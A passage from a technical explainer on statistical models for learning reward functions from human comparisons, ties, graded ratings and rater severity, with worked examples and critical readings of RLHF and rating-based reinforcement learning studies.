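$$P(A\succ B)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{R_A-R_B}{\sqrt2\,s}\right).$$

With $s=1$, eight wins in ten give an estimated difference of 1.19. This number is smaller only because the two models use different units, and both predict that A wins with probability 0.8.

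The Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models assign different probabilities to upsets. Suppose both give A an 80% chance of being preferred to B. If A's lead in reward then triples, B's chance falls to one in 65 under Bradley–Terry and about one in 173 under Thurstone. A mistaken click by a rater therefore distorts a Thurstone fit more. Under Bradley–Terry, the gradient of a comparison's log-likelihood with respect to the reward difference never exceeds 1 in magnitude, whereas under Thurstone's Gaussian noise it keeps growing as the choice becomes less probable.

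### Rankings of three or more

The Gumbel assumption also gives a simple formula for rankings, the Plackett–Luce model. The rater in effect picks the best output, then the best of those left, each time in proportion to strength. For three outputs,

$$P(A\succ B\succ C)=\frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A}+e^{R_B}+e^{R_C}}\cdot\frac{e^{R_B}}{e^{R_B}+e^{R_C}}.$$

If outputs A, B and C have strengths 4, 2 and 1, the ranking A, B, C has probability 4/7 × 2/3, or about 0.38, and the reverse order has probability about 0.05. With two outputs, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model.

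Developers often split rankings into pairs instead. For InstructGPT, raters ranked between 4 and 9 responses to each prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. According to Lambert, the reward model overfitted when its developers shuffled these pairs into the data as if they were unrelated, so they kept each prompt's pairs together and averaged their losses. Splitting also changes the likelihood. If three responses have strengths 4, 2 and 1, independent comparisons of each pair form a cycle 18% of the time, which no ranking can contain. The Plackett–Luce likelihood assigns cycles zero probability, and the developers of the Starling language models used it.

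The convenience depends on Luce's choice axiom, under which the odds between A and B do not depend on the other options. Fang and colleagues mention the standard counterexample, the red bus and the blue bus. With responses, suppose a rater is indifferent between A and B, and the generator adds a near copy of B. The model then gives A a one-third chance of coming first, but a rater who sees the two copies as one response would still put A first half the time. This could easily happen because samples from one language model often resemble each other.

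### Ties

The Bradley–Terry model does not allow ties. Rao and Kupper added a threshold in 1967, so the rater names a winner only if the perceived difference exceeds $\ln\kappa$. *Probabilistic Models over Ordered Partitions with Application in Learning to Rank* (2010) gives the resulting probability that A wins as $e^{R_A}/(e^{R_A}+\kappa e^{R_B})$. Glenn and David had done the same for Thurstone's model in 1960, as *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) recounts. Davidson's 1970 model instead treats a tie as a third outcome with weight $\nu$ times the geometric mean of the two strengths. The table uses $\kappa=2$ and $\nu=1$, which make all three outcomes equally likely when the returns are equal.

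| Model | A's lead | A wins | Tie | B wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rao–Kupper | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Rao–Kupper | ln 4 | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Davidson | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Davidson | ln 4 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.14 |

Davidson's model keeps the odds of A against B at four to one, while the threshold model raises them to six to one. Davidson's model therefore still satisfies the choice axiom, as *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) notes.

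A simpler method counts a tie as half a win for each side. This gives the same gradients as Davidson's model when $\nu$ is close to zero, so it implicitly treats ties as rare. Lack of data may be a bigger obstacle to handling ties better than theory is. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) found benefits from modelling ties but had no human-labelled preference data that included them.

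### Clips of robots and games

In the 2017 experiments of Christiano and colleagues, contractors compared pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long. They could prefer one clip, call the two equal or say that they could not compare them. Each answer took three to five seconds on average. The researchers dropped the incomparable pairs, counted each tie as half a preference for each clip and fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the remaining comparisons.

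They also assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, because people sometimes make mistakes even when the better clip is obvious. The probability of preferring A becomes $0.05+0.9\,g(\Delta)$, which stays between 0.05 and 0.95. If A wins eight of ten comparisons, the estimated difference is now $\ln 5$, or 1.61, because random answers now account for some of B's wins. A single answer can lower the log-likelihood by at most 3.0, so one mistake can't dominate the estimate.

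On eight simulated robotics tasks, training on 700 human comparisons of clips per task worked nearly as well as reinforcement learning with the true reward. Training was also tested with answers from a program that always preferred the clip with more true reward. Human answers ranged from half as efficient as the program's to equally efficient, depending on the task. The exception was a task with a four-legged robot called Ant, where human answers worked clearly better, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer a robot that stood upright.

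Seven Atari games were harder, even with 5,500 human comparisons each. Most agents improved a lot, but several stayed well below agents trained on the game's score. Agents trained on human answers often did about as well as agents trained on 40% fewer answers from the program. In Qbert, the agent trained on human answers never beat the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the driving game Enduro, people rewarded any progress towards overtaking, and the agent trained on their answers beat the one trained on the score. The human results come from single runs, so small differences mean little.

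The best evidence for the method came from a task with no reward function. The researchers themselves made 900 comparisons in less than an hour, and from these a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips and land upright.

Christiano and colleagues also tested scores against comparisons by fitting the reward model to the exact total reward of each clip with least squares. On the robotics tasks, comparisons worked much better, even though exact totals contain more information. The researchers suspect that the rewards varied too much in scale for regression to work well. On the Atari games, where they had reduced rewards to little more than their sign, neither format was consistently better. Collecting all the comparisons at the start of training did more harm. An agent trained this way on Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so it repeated the same volley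 endlessly.

### How language models changed the practice

Language-model developers kept the loss but changed most of the procedure around it. Raters now compare complete responses to the same prompt, and the reward model usually scores each response as a whole. Reward learning is now a separate stage that finishes before reinforcement learning begins. The standard loss does not account for raters answering at random. Lambert reports that developers usually train the reward model for only one pass over the comparisons, because more passes lead to overfitting.

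When responses are compared only within a prompt, adding a constant to all the scores for that prompt does not change the likelihood. Scores may therefore not show which of two responses to different prompts is better. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, the best model's scores on test responses ranged from −33.5 to 2.7, and a response scoring −15 was as likely to be the better of its pair as the worse. Regression on ratings from 0 to 4 gives predictions that mostly stay in that range, so a developer can discard responses predicted to score below 2. With Bradley–Terry scores, the developer can only keep the best of several responses to one prompt.

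### Scores and comparisons of the same responses

Most studies can't show whether ratings or comparisons work better, because the prompts and responses differ too. *HelpSteer2-Preference* collects both for the same prompts and responses. Three to five annotators saw each prompt with two responses, rated both on five attributes, then said which was slightly better, better or much better than the other. They could reject both responses as invalid but could not declare a tie, a rule meant to make them look closely at small differences.

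For each pair, the researchers averaged the three most similar judgements. They dropped 10% of pairs because even those three differed too much, and another 22% because the average was close to zero, which left 7,118 pairs. The filtering raised agreement between annotators from 0.49 to 0.88, measured by a weighted kappa where 1 is perfect agreement. All reward models started from the same 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1.

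| Training | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Bradley–Terry, direction of preference only | 91.5 |
| Bradley–Terry, pairs weighted by strength of preference | 92.7 |
| Regression, then unweighted Bradley–Terry | 92.7 |
| Regression, then weighted Bradley–Terry | 93.7 |
| Weighted Bradley–Terry, then regression | 92.2 |
| Regression, then weighted Bradley–Terry on pairs made from the ratings | 92.9 |

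The researchers conclude that the format matters little as long as the loss uses everything the annotators reported. The near tie between 93.0 and 92.7 supports this conclusion, but the smaller gaps in the table should be interpreted with caution. RewardBench has 2,985 tasks, so a score near 93 has a sampling error of about half a point even if every task counts equally. The researchers also saved several versions of each model during training and reported the one that scored highest on RewardBench. In addition, the regression models could learn from pairs that the filter had removed from the comparison data.

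Turning the ratings into pairs did not improve the regression model, so the small gain to 93.7 in the last row probably came from new information in the comparisons. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases, a difference that a five-point scale is too coarse to record. Extrapolating the change in the model's parameters from the regression stage to the comparison stage raised the best score to 94.1.

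*A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* found a large advantage for regression in 40 smaller models, of 0.5 to 10 billion parameters, though the advantage narrowed for the stronger base models. But their Bradley–Terry training used only the direction of each preference, and the 70-billion-parameter model scored 1.2 points lower with direction alone than with pairs weighted by strength. Developers who have a small model and can choose the format would benefit from collecting ratings, and those who collect comparisons would benefit from also asking how strong each preference is.

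### Cycles and disagreement

A return is a single number, so it can't represent raters who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Suppose raters express each of these preferences two times in three and see all three pairs equally often. The maximum-likelihood fit then gives A, B and C the same return and predicts a 50% chance of either choice in every pair. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) attributes such cycles to raters judging different pairs on different qualities, such as accuracy in one comparison and tone in the next.

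A few observed cycles don't refute the Bradley–Terry model, though. Even if the model is exactly right, when A, B and C have equal returns, comparing each pair once produces a cycle a quarter of the time. Evidence against the model has to come from majority preferences that form a cycle and persist over many repetitions.

Persistent cycles can also come from disagreement between raters who are each perfectly consistent. If a third of raters rank the responses A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) similarly uses a mixture of several orderings to account for cycles that look incoherent in language models' pooled choices.

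*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that when raters' choices don't follow the Bradley–Terry model, the fit still recovers, with enough data, the version of the model whose predictions are closest to the true choice probabilities. Closeness is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log-probability lost by predicting with the wrong probabilities, and each pair is weighted by how often raters compared it. The fit can therefore be wrong about a pair that raters never compared. If nobody compares C with A in the cycle above, the fit gives A, B and C strengths of 4, 2 and 1, so it predicts that A beats C 80% of the time, when raters would choose C two times in three.

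Sun and Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, offer a different defence, arguing that a reward model only has to put responses in the right order, so any rescaling that preserves the order will do. They propose ordinary binary classifiers as an alternative and compare the approaches in more than 12,000 experimental setups. Order is enough for picking the best of several responses, provided that an order exists, but not for training a generator to maximise average reward. Suppose three responses have true returns of 0, 6 and 10. A generator that always gives the middle response averages 6, while one that alternates between the other two averages 5. Rescaling the returns to 0, 1 and 10 preserves their order but changes the averages to 1 and 5, so the alternating generator now scores higher. Order is also not enough for step rewards, because a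 rescaled return generally no longer splits into a sum over steps.

Other models can represent cycles directly. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes the General Preference Model, which gives each pair of responses a score that changes sign when the two are swapped. This is a serious drawback for reward learning, because such a model doesn't assign a return to a single sequence, so there is no return to divide among the steps.

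Disagreement among raters is harder to dismiss than cycles, since the comparisons may not reveal it. Suppose half the raters rank three responses A, B, C and the other half C, B, A. Every pair splits evenly, as if all raters were indifferent, and the Bradley–Terry model assigns all three responses the same return. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof that pairwise choices alone cannot identify the types of annotator and that rankings of at least three responses are needed. In the example, complete rankings reveal the two groups because nobody puts B first. Splitting the rankings into pairs before training discards this information. A mixture model with a separate set of returns for each group can use it if the rankings are kept whole, although Fang and colleagues call such mixtures notoriously difficult to analyse.

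## Ratings in ordered categories

Many questionnaires ask for a grade, such as bad, neutral or good, instead of a number. Grades have an order, but the step from bad to neutral need not be as large as the step from neutral to good. Squared-error fitting requires a number for every grade, and coding the grades as 0, 1 and 2 assumes that the steps are equal. Models for ordered categories instead estimate the step sizes from the ratings.

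### Thresholds on the scale of returns

The standard choice is the ordered logit model, which McCullagh described in 1980 and which Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, apply to reward learning. It assumes that a rater perceives a sequence's return with a random error and reports the grade whose interval contains the perceived value. For $K$ grades, the thresholds $\zeta_1<\dots<\zeta_{K-1}$ cut the scale of returns into $K$ intervals. If the error has a logistic distribution, the probability of grade $k$ or lower is $g(\zeta_k-R)$, where $g$ is the same logistic function as in the Bradley–Terry model. The probability of exactly grade $k$ is the difference between two such values:

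$$P(\text{grade}=k)=g(\zeta_k-R)-g(\zeta_{k-1}-R),\qquad \zeta_0=-\infty,\ \zeta_K=+\infty.$$

Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1 and a conversation has a return of 0.5. The probability of a bad rating is $g(-1.5)=0.18$. The probability of a neutral or worse rating is $g(0.5)=0.62$, so the probability of a neutral rating is 0.44 and that of a good rating is 0.38.

| Return | Bad | Neutral | Good |
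|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.73 |

Raising the return by 1 multiplies the odds of scoring above any given threshold by $e$, about 2.7. The ordered probit model has Gaussian errors, so $\Phi$ replaces $g$. A rater who rounds a noisy score to a whole number follows an ordered probit model with thresholds halfway between consecutive whole numbers.

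The fitting algorithm can estimate the thresholds along with $\theta$, using the raters' inconsistency to determine the distances between them. With thresholds at −1 and 1, a conversation midway between them has a 46% chance of a neutral grade, which is the highest possible. If the thresholds were twice as far apart, that chance would be 76%. So if some kinds of conversation are almost always graded neutral, the neutral interval must be wide compared with the noise.

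The derivative of the log-probability of the observed grade with respect to the return is the probability of a lower grade minus the probability of a higher one. At a return of 0.5, the derivative is 0.62 for a grade of good, -0.20 for neutral, and -0.82 for bad, so a good grade raises the estimated return and the other two lower it. If raters follow the model, these effects cancel when weighted by how often each grade occurs, so on average the gradient does not move the fit away from the true return.

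### Grading one clip at a time

White, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a different model for grades and tested it on short clips of simulated robots. They preferred grades to comparisons because a rater who compares two poor clips cannot report that both are bad.

Their reward model is a neural network. They put each clip's discounted return, $\hat R(\tau)$, on a scale from 0 to 1:

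$$\tilde R(\tau)=\frac{\hat R(\tau)-\min\hat R}{\max\hat R-\min\hat R},$$

where the minimum and maximum run over all rated clips. Multiplying every step reward by the same positive number therefore changes nothing, and neither does adding a constant to every step reward if all clips have the same length.

The algorithm sets the boundaries between grades so that the share of clips in each interval of predicted return matches the share the rater gave each grade. Suppose a rater called five of ten clips bad, three neutral and two good. The algorithm sorts the clips by predicted return and places one boundary halfway between the fifth and sixth clips and the other halfway between the eighth and ninth. If the fifth and sixth clips have returns of 0.4 and 0.5, and the eighth and ninth have 0.7 and 0.9, the boundaries are 0.45 and 0.8. Some clips may still be in the wrong interval for their grade.

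With grades numbered from 0 to $n-1$ and boundaries $B_0=0,\ B_1,\dots,B_n=1$, the probability of grade $i$ is

$$Q_i=\frac{\exp\!\big(-k(\tilde R-B_i)(\tilde R-B_{i+1})\big)}{\sum_{j=0}^{n-1}\exp\!\big(-k(\tilde R-B_j)(\tilde R-B_{j+1})\big)}.$$

The product in the exponent is negative only when the return lies between the grade's two boundaries, so the minus sign makes that grade the most probable. The constant $k$ represents how consistent the rater is. In the example, with $k=30$, a clip with a return of 0.6 has a 0.94 probability of being graded neutral and a 0.03 probability of receiving each other grade. Training maximises the sum of the log-probabilities of the observed grades. Only the reward model is fitted by maximum likelihood, because the boundaries come from matching shares. The ordered logit model would fit both by maximum likelihood.

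Rose, White and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Optimization of Ratings-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tried values of $k$ from 0.1 to 10 on three simulated robots, with two or six grades derived from the true reward. A value of 1, which is surprisingly small, worked best in four of the six cases. At $k=1$, the model gives even the best clip in the example only a 40% chance of being called good, so the fit mostly pushes good clips towards 1 and bad clips towards 0. Rose and colleagues also changed the activation function, the nonlinear part of the network's units, which more than doubled a running robot's score in the two-grade case. Such choices can matter as much as the format of the feedback.

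### Grades against comparisons

In simulations by White and colleagues, five or six grades worked better than pairwise comparisons on the two-legged Walker. On a four-legged robot, two or three grades worked better than comparisons, but more grades lowered performance. The simulated rater divided the range of true returns into equal intervals, which may have suited one task better than the other. One of the researchers also graded clips of a running robot on scales with two to eight grades. Scales with three to seven grades worked better than those with two or eight, based on three runs each.

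White and colleagues then recruited 20 people who didn't know the tasks. Seven taught a robot called Cheetah to run, seven taught another called Swimmer to swim, and six taught the one-legged Hopper to do a backflip. Each person spent 30 minutes grading single clips as good or bad and 30 minutes comparing pairs, in random order. The clips lasted one to two seconds.

People gave 14.03 grades a minute but 8.7 comparisons. When there are only two grades, a grade or a comparison carries at most one bit of information, so grading could provide up to 61% more information in the same time. Participants also found grading less demanding and less discouraging, although they liked the two formats equally.

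The robots' performance gives weaker evidence. Robots trained on grades did about as well as those trained on comparisons, or better, and the average for Cheetah included one participant whose graded run failed badly. White and colleagues report that grades were consistently better for the three best participants in each task, but this result is hard to interpret because they chose those participants by their results. They judged the backflips from videos themselves and preferred the one learned from grades.

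### Returns within a grade

Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, object that this loss pulls every return towards the middle of its grade's interval. Suppose two clips are both graded "neutral", but one is barely better than "bad" and the other is almost "good". The loss is lower if the reward model gives them the same return in the middle, so a flexible model can fit the grades better than the true reward does. They prove that the true reward may not minimise the loss, using a counterexample in which the reward puts every clip in a grade slightly above the middle of that grade's interval.

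The pull works differently at the ends of the scale. The term $\tilde R^2$ appears in the exponent for every grade, so it cancels, and the ratio of neighbouring grades' probabilities is

$$\frac{Q_{i+1}}{Q_i}=\exp\!\big(k\,(B_{i+2}-B_i)(\tilde R-B_{i+1})\big).$$

The log-odds between neighbouring grades are therefore linear in the return. The top grade becomes more probable as the return rises to 1, and the bottom grade becomes more probable as the return falls to 0. Only the inner grades are most probable near the middle of their intervals. With two grades, the model is logistic regression with a threshold at $B_1$. The human study by White and colleagues used two grades, so a pull towards the middle of an interval can't explain its results, though the fit would still push the predicted returns of good clips together near 1.

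The ordered logit model has the same property, since a neutral grade leaves the estimated return unchanged only when lower and higher grades are equally likely. The objection therefore applies well beyond one formula, but it assumes that raters make no errors. In the proof, a clip that is almost good is always graded neutral. A noisy rater would sometimes grade it good, and those grades would keep its estimated return above the middle. If the noise follows the assumed model, the true reward maximises the expected log-likelihood.

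### A loss based on ranks

The alternative that Kharyal and colleagues propose, called R4, is not a likelihood, because it assigns no probability to a grade. At each training step, the algorithm draws one clip from every grade and ranks the clips by predicted return, with 0 for the lowest. It then minimises the mean squared difference between ranks and grades:

$$L=\frac1n\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\big(\text{rank}(\tau_i)-c_i\big)^2,$$

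where $c_i$ is the grade of clip $\tau_i$. If clips with grades 1, 2 and 0 have ranks 0, 2 and 1, the loss is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or 0.67. Ordinary ranks jump when two returns change places and otherwise stay constant, so they give no useful gradient. R4 uses soft ranks, which change smoothly with the returns.

The guarantee needs three assumptions: people grade without errors according to some true return, the reward model can represent the true reward, and the soft ranks equal the real ones. Under these assumptions, a reward minimises the loss exactly when it ranks every clip above all clips with lower grades. Kharyal and colleagues call the set of such rewards complete because it contains the true reward, and minimal because no method could rule out any other member without further assumptions. A second theorem allows some error in the soft ranks, up to 0.41 per rank when there are four grades.

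The set is also very large because the loss depends only on the order of the returns. Order alone is not enough to train a generator to maximise average reward. The ordered logit model can also estimate the distances between returns, but only through its assumption about noise. It places two clips close together if raters often confuse their grades. R4 avoids that assumption but loses the information about distance.

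Kharyal and colleagues also consider grades with errors. They show that the expected loss for a clip is smallest when its rank equals its average grade, so the clips are still ranked in the right order as long as better clips get better grades on average. They don't account for how these errors affect which clips the algorithm samples together.

In the fairest of their tests, the two methods differed only in the loss. Both learned a reward from the same balanced set of simulated grades, and a standard algorithm then trained a robot on each reward. On Reacher, where an arm must touch a target, the average score was −19.9 with R4 and −39.1 with the loss from White and colleagues (higher is better). On Half Cheetah, the scores were 3,638 and 1,746 respectively, but they varied so much over five runs that the difference in final score was not statistically significant. On a double pendulum, both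 methods reached similar final scores, though R4 learned faster.

In another set of tests, the grades arrived while the robot was learning.

| Task | R4 | Loss from White and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 737 | 77 |
| Walker, standing | 594 | 239 |
| Cheetah, running | 748 | 111 |
| Humanoid, standing | 537 | 5 |
| Quadruped, walking | 501 | 438 |
| Quadruped, running | 451 | 467 |

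The differences on the quadruped tasks were not significant. The large differences on other tasks are hard to attribute to the loss alone, because R4 also had its own method of choosing clips, more feedback early in training and a grading scale that changed over time. Rose and colleagues got scores between 839 and 931 on Walker with the method of White and colleagues, using 1,000 simulated ratings and a different reinforcement learning algorithm. The score of 77 is therefore probably due largely to the set-up.

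R4 also did well with human grades. Eight people, most of them with a background in computing, each gave 100 grades for Reacher, Hopper or both. They chose their own scales, using between 4 and 12 levels. The average score on Reacher was −27.7 with R4 and −44.6 with the older loss. On Hopper, where the task this time was to hop forward, the averages were 1,410 and 724, respectively. Both differences were significant. Simulated grades on Reacher gave only slightly better results than human ones.

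Some participants gave a particular grade to only one clip. Because R4 draws a clip from every grade at each step, that clip appears in every ranking. One careless rating can then have as much influence as all the ratings in a common grade, whereas each rating counts only once in a likelihood. The results suggest that this did little harm here, but a larger study could check by removing rare grades.

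### Grades as classes and as numbers

*Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* (Wu, White and colleagues, 2025) keeps the older class probabilities and adds a regression on targets computed from the grades. The target for a clip is $\log(1+0.5\,S)$, where $S$ is the clip's grade summed over its steps. With 50 steps, grades 0, 1 and 2 become targets of 0, 3.3 and 3.9, so the analyst has again chosen the distances between grades in advance. The logarithm keeps the targets for high grades from growing too large, but it also makes the gap between grades 0 and 1 almost five times as large as the gap between 1 and 2.

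Training sets the balance between the two parts automatically. A part with loss $L$ adds $L/(2\lambda^2)+\log\lambda$ to the total loss, where $\lambda$ is learned along with the reward. This expression is smallest at $\lambda^2=L$, so the part that fits worse gets less weight. Wu and colleagues derive the formula from Gaussian likelihoods, but the total is not the likelihood of the ratings because it counts every rating twice, once as a class and once as a number.

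On six simulated control tasks, the combination beat classification alone. With a suitable number of grades, it also beat a standard algorithm trained on the true reward. Learned weights usually did better than equal weights. A program generated all 2,000 ratings in each test. The comparison with the true reward uses the best number of grades for each task, which favors the combination.

### Graded comparisons

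Raters can also grade a comparison by saying how much better one response is. In HelpSteer2 and its successor HelpSteer3, the grade runs from −3 (much worse) to 3 (much better). Developers have used three simple rules to include the grade in the Bradley–Terry loss. Here $\Delta$ is the chosen response's return minus the rejected one's, and the settings are listed from the strongest preference to the weakest.

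| Rule | Loss for one comparison | Typical settings |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | $-\log g(\Delta-m)$ | $m$ = 3, 2, 1, 0 |
| Weight | $-w\log g(\Delta)$ | $w$ = 3, 2, 1 |
| Soft label | $-p\log g(\Delta)-(1-p)\log g(-\Delta)$ | $p$ = 0.95, 0.85, 0.75, 0.65 |

The margin rule comes from Llama 2, and *HelpSteer2-Preference* introduced the weights. A weight of 3 has the same effect as three raters independently making the same choice. A margin requires a larger lead for a stronger preference. Soft labels set a specific target for the lead, because the loss is smallest at $\Delta=\ln(p/(1-p))$, which is 2.9, 1.7, 1.1 and 0.6 for the four settings.

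Afsharrad and colleagues criticise these rules because none of them describes how people choose a grade. The developer must also set the numbers by hand and reset them whenever the scale changes. They instead apply the ordered logit model to the difference in returns. Six thresholds divide the possible differences into seven intervals, and a difference between the two middle thresholds means that the responses are about equal. The model reduces to the Rao–Kupper model of ties if it has only those two thresholds, at $-\ln\kappa$ and $\ln\kappa$, and to the Bradley–Terry model if it has a single threshold at zero.

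Suppose the thresholds are ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±3 and response A leads B by 1. From much better to much worse, the probabilities of the seven grades for A are 0.12, 0.26, 0.24, 0.20, 0.11, 0.06 and 0.02. The algorithm learns the thresholds together with the reward model. It represents each gap between adjacent thresholds as the exponential of an unconstrained number, which keeps the thresholds in order. A regularisation penalty on their squares is necessary because thresholds and returns can otherwise grow together without limit when the model orders all the training data correctly.

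If swapping the two responses only changes the sign of the grade, the thresholds must be symmetric around zero, so three numbers determine all six. Afsharrad and colleagues also tried six independent thresholds, which could capture a rater who finds it easier to praise the response shown first. They tried another loss as well, which sums a logistic penalty over all thresholds. This all-threshold loss penalizes large errors more, but it isn't the likelihood of the grade.

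The experiments used three language models of seven or eight billion parameters. The table compares the percentage scores of symmetric learned thresholds with those of the best of the three simple rules in each case. RM-Bench is a test like RewardBench that also checks whether a reward model detects subtle errors and is unaffected by style.

| Data and base model | RewardBench, best simple rule | RewardBench, learned thresholds | RM-Bench, best simple rule | RM-Bench, learned thresholds |
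|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, Llama | 80.2 (margin) | 84.3 | 65.7 (margin) | 65.1 |
| HelpSteer2, Mistral | 80.0 (weight) | 77.9 | 63.0 (weight) | 64.7 |
| HelpSteer2, Zephyr | 80.7 (soft label) | 76.8 | 62.7 (soft label) | 63.7 |
| HelpSteer3, Llama | 80.5 (soft label) | 80.7 | 67.3 (weight) | 67.6 |
| HelpSteer3, Mistral | 75.6 (weight) | 74.9 | 62.0 (margin) | 60.1 |
| HelpSteer3, Zephyr | 73.0 (weight) | 76.4 | 60.9 (margin) | 61.5 |

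A simple rule scored highest in three of six cases on RewardBench and two of six on RM-Bench. On RM-Bench, with Llama and HelpSteer2, the all-threshold loss scored 65.8, narrowly beating the margin rule.

A developer would have to pick one rule without knowing which would score highest. Averaged over the six cases, learned thresholds score 78.5 on RewardBench, compared with 76.8 for weights, the best single rule on that benchmark. On RM-Bench, learned thresholds score 63.8, compared with 62.8 for margins. Each figure comes from one training run, so the advantage is plausible but small. It is also less than the 2% to 5% average improvement that Afsharrad and colleagues report.

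The gains were largest over plain Bradley–Terry training, which ignores the strength of preference. With Llama and HelpSteer2, learned thresholds reduced the number of errors on RewardBench from 433 to 282. When the model gave the wrong response a higher return, the average margin was 0.50 instead of 3.83. Part of the drop in margin may only reflect a difference in scale, since the penalty on thresholds keeps all returns small and plain Bradley–Terry training has no such limit. Dividing each margin by the model's typical difference in return would make the comparison fair.

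Learned thresholds also predict the grades themselves. Afsharrad and colleagues tested whether training a reward model with a simple rule, freezing it and then fitting thresholds would work as well as learning both together. On 448 held-out comparisons from HelpSteer2, joint training predicted the exact grade 29.7% of the time and came within one grade 72.5% of the time. The best model with thresholds fitted afterwards scored 16.1% and 48.7%. Random guessing among the seven grades would be exactly right 14% of the time, so the models with thresholds fitted afterwards had learned little about preference strength that carried over to new responses. Joint training overfitted too, predicting the exact grade for 60.2% of its training data.

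Small errors in the grades did little harm. Afsharrad and colleagues moved each training grade up or down one step at random, except that grades at either end of the scale could only stay or move inwards. The RewardBench score was 84.6, compared with 84.3 for clean data. Replacing half the grades with random ones lowered it to 75.7. The researchers describe the one-step shifts as systematic errors, but shifts in both directions largely cancel out, so the test doesn't cover a rater who is always one step too generous.

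### A probability for every grade

The Ordinal Probabilistic Reward Model in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* uses grades from 1 to 9. It needs no extra output layer because the language model already assigns a probability to each digit as the next token. It rescales these nine probabilities to sum to one and uses the probability-weighted average grade as the reward.

The training data can be ordinary comparisons without grades. If $p_c$ and $p_r$ are the distributions for the chosen and rejected responses, the model's probability of the observed choice is

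$$P(c\succ r)=\sum_{s=1}^{9}p_c(s)\sum_{s'<s}p_r(s').$$

Training maximises the logarithm of the probability that a grade drawn for the chosen response exceeds one drawn for the rejected response. Equal grades count as failures, even though the annotator had to choose. If both distributions are uniform over the grades 1 to 9, each response wins with probability 4/9 and they tie with probability 1/9. Making ties rarer can therefore improve the fit by itself, which favours moving chosen responses towards 9 and rejected ones towards 1.

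Comparisons alone do not tie a grade of 7 to any particular level of quality. The developers therefore label some responses good, normal or bad and train the model to put most of its probability on grades 7–9, 4–6 or 1–3, respectively. For a 32-billion-parameter model, these labels cut the calibration error (the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy) on RewardBench from 10.6% to 5.2%.

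Even without the quality labels, this model scored 1.1 to 2.1 percentage points higher on four benchmarks than the same base model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss. Using the most probable grade as the reward instead of the average grade lowered accuracy by 8.7 to 17.5 points, mainly because it produced too many ties. Adding the quality labels raised scores on two of the benchmarks but lowered the RewardBench score from 91.3 to 88.9. The developers suspect errors in the labels, which came from an AI system with only simple manual correction.

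## Differences between raters

The evaluation models so far treat all evaluations as if they came from the same person. In practice, a developer collects them from dozens or thousands of people, who differ in strictness, care and taste. If these people also see different sequences, differences between raters can show up in the fitted rewards as differences between sequences.

### Severity learned as quality

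Suppose a lenient and a severe rater each score four conversations with the appointment system. In half of the eight conversations, the system repeats back what it heard. Both raters take off one point for this, but the severe rater scores everything three points lower than the lenient one would.

| | System repeats back | System does not |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient rater | three conversations, 6 points each | one conversation, 7 points |
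| Severe rater | one conversation, 3 points | three conversations, 4 points each |
| Average of all scores | 5.25 | 4.75 |

Least squares on the pooled scores estimates that repeating back raises the score by half a point, although both raters penalise it. Collecting more ratings in the same way makes this estimate more precise but does not correct it.

The remedy is to give each rater $j$ a severity $\rho_j$ and model the score as

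$$v_{ij}=R_\theta(\tau_i)-\rho_j+\eta_{ij}.$$

With Gaussian noise, maximum likelihood is still least squares, with one extra unknown per rater, so a single regression estimates both the severities and $\theta$. In this example, the estimates are −1 for repeating back and 3 for the severity gap. Adding the same constant to every return and every severity leaves the predicted ratings unchanged, so analysts usually fix the average severity at zero.

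A cruder correction subtracts each rater's own average score before pooling. In the example this gives −0.75, which now has the right sign but is too small in magnitude, because the lenient rater saw many conversations with repetition, which lowered that rater's average.

Comparisons avoid the problem, since a severity that lowers both returns equally disappears from their difference.

### How much overlap the raters need

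Now suppose the lenient rater sees only conversations with repetition and the severe rater sees only those without. The average scores are 6 and 4. The difference of 2 could come from a repetition penalty of 1 and a severity gap of 3, or from a repetition bonus of 2 and no severity gap. Winsteps' *Subset connectedness*, a help page for the rating-analysis program Facets, explains that in such cases the program reports one of infinitely many equally likely solutions.

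Psychometricians, who study measurement by tests and ratings, usually give every output its own unknown quality. Any two raters must then be linked, either by outputs they have both rated or through a chain of other raters. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) recommends three to five raters per output, but warns that this isn't enough if one group of raters never shares outputs with another. If most outputs can have only one rating, the best plan according to *Many-Facet Rasch Designs* (DeMars, Shapovalov and Hathcoat, 2023) is to link the raters by having them all judge one additional set of outputs.

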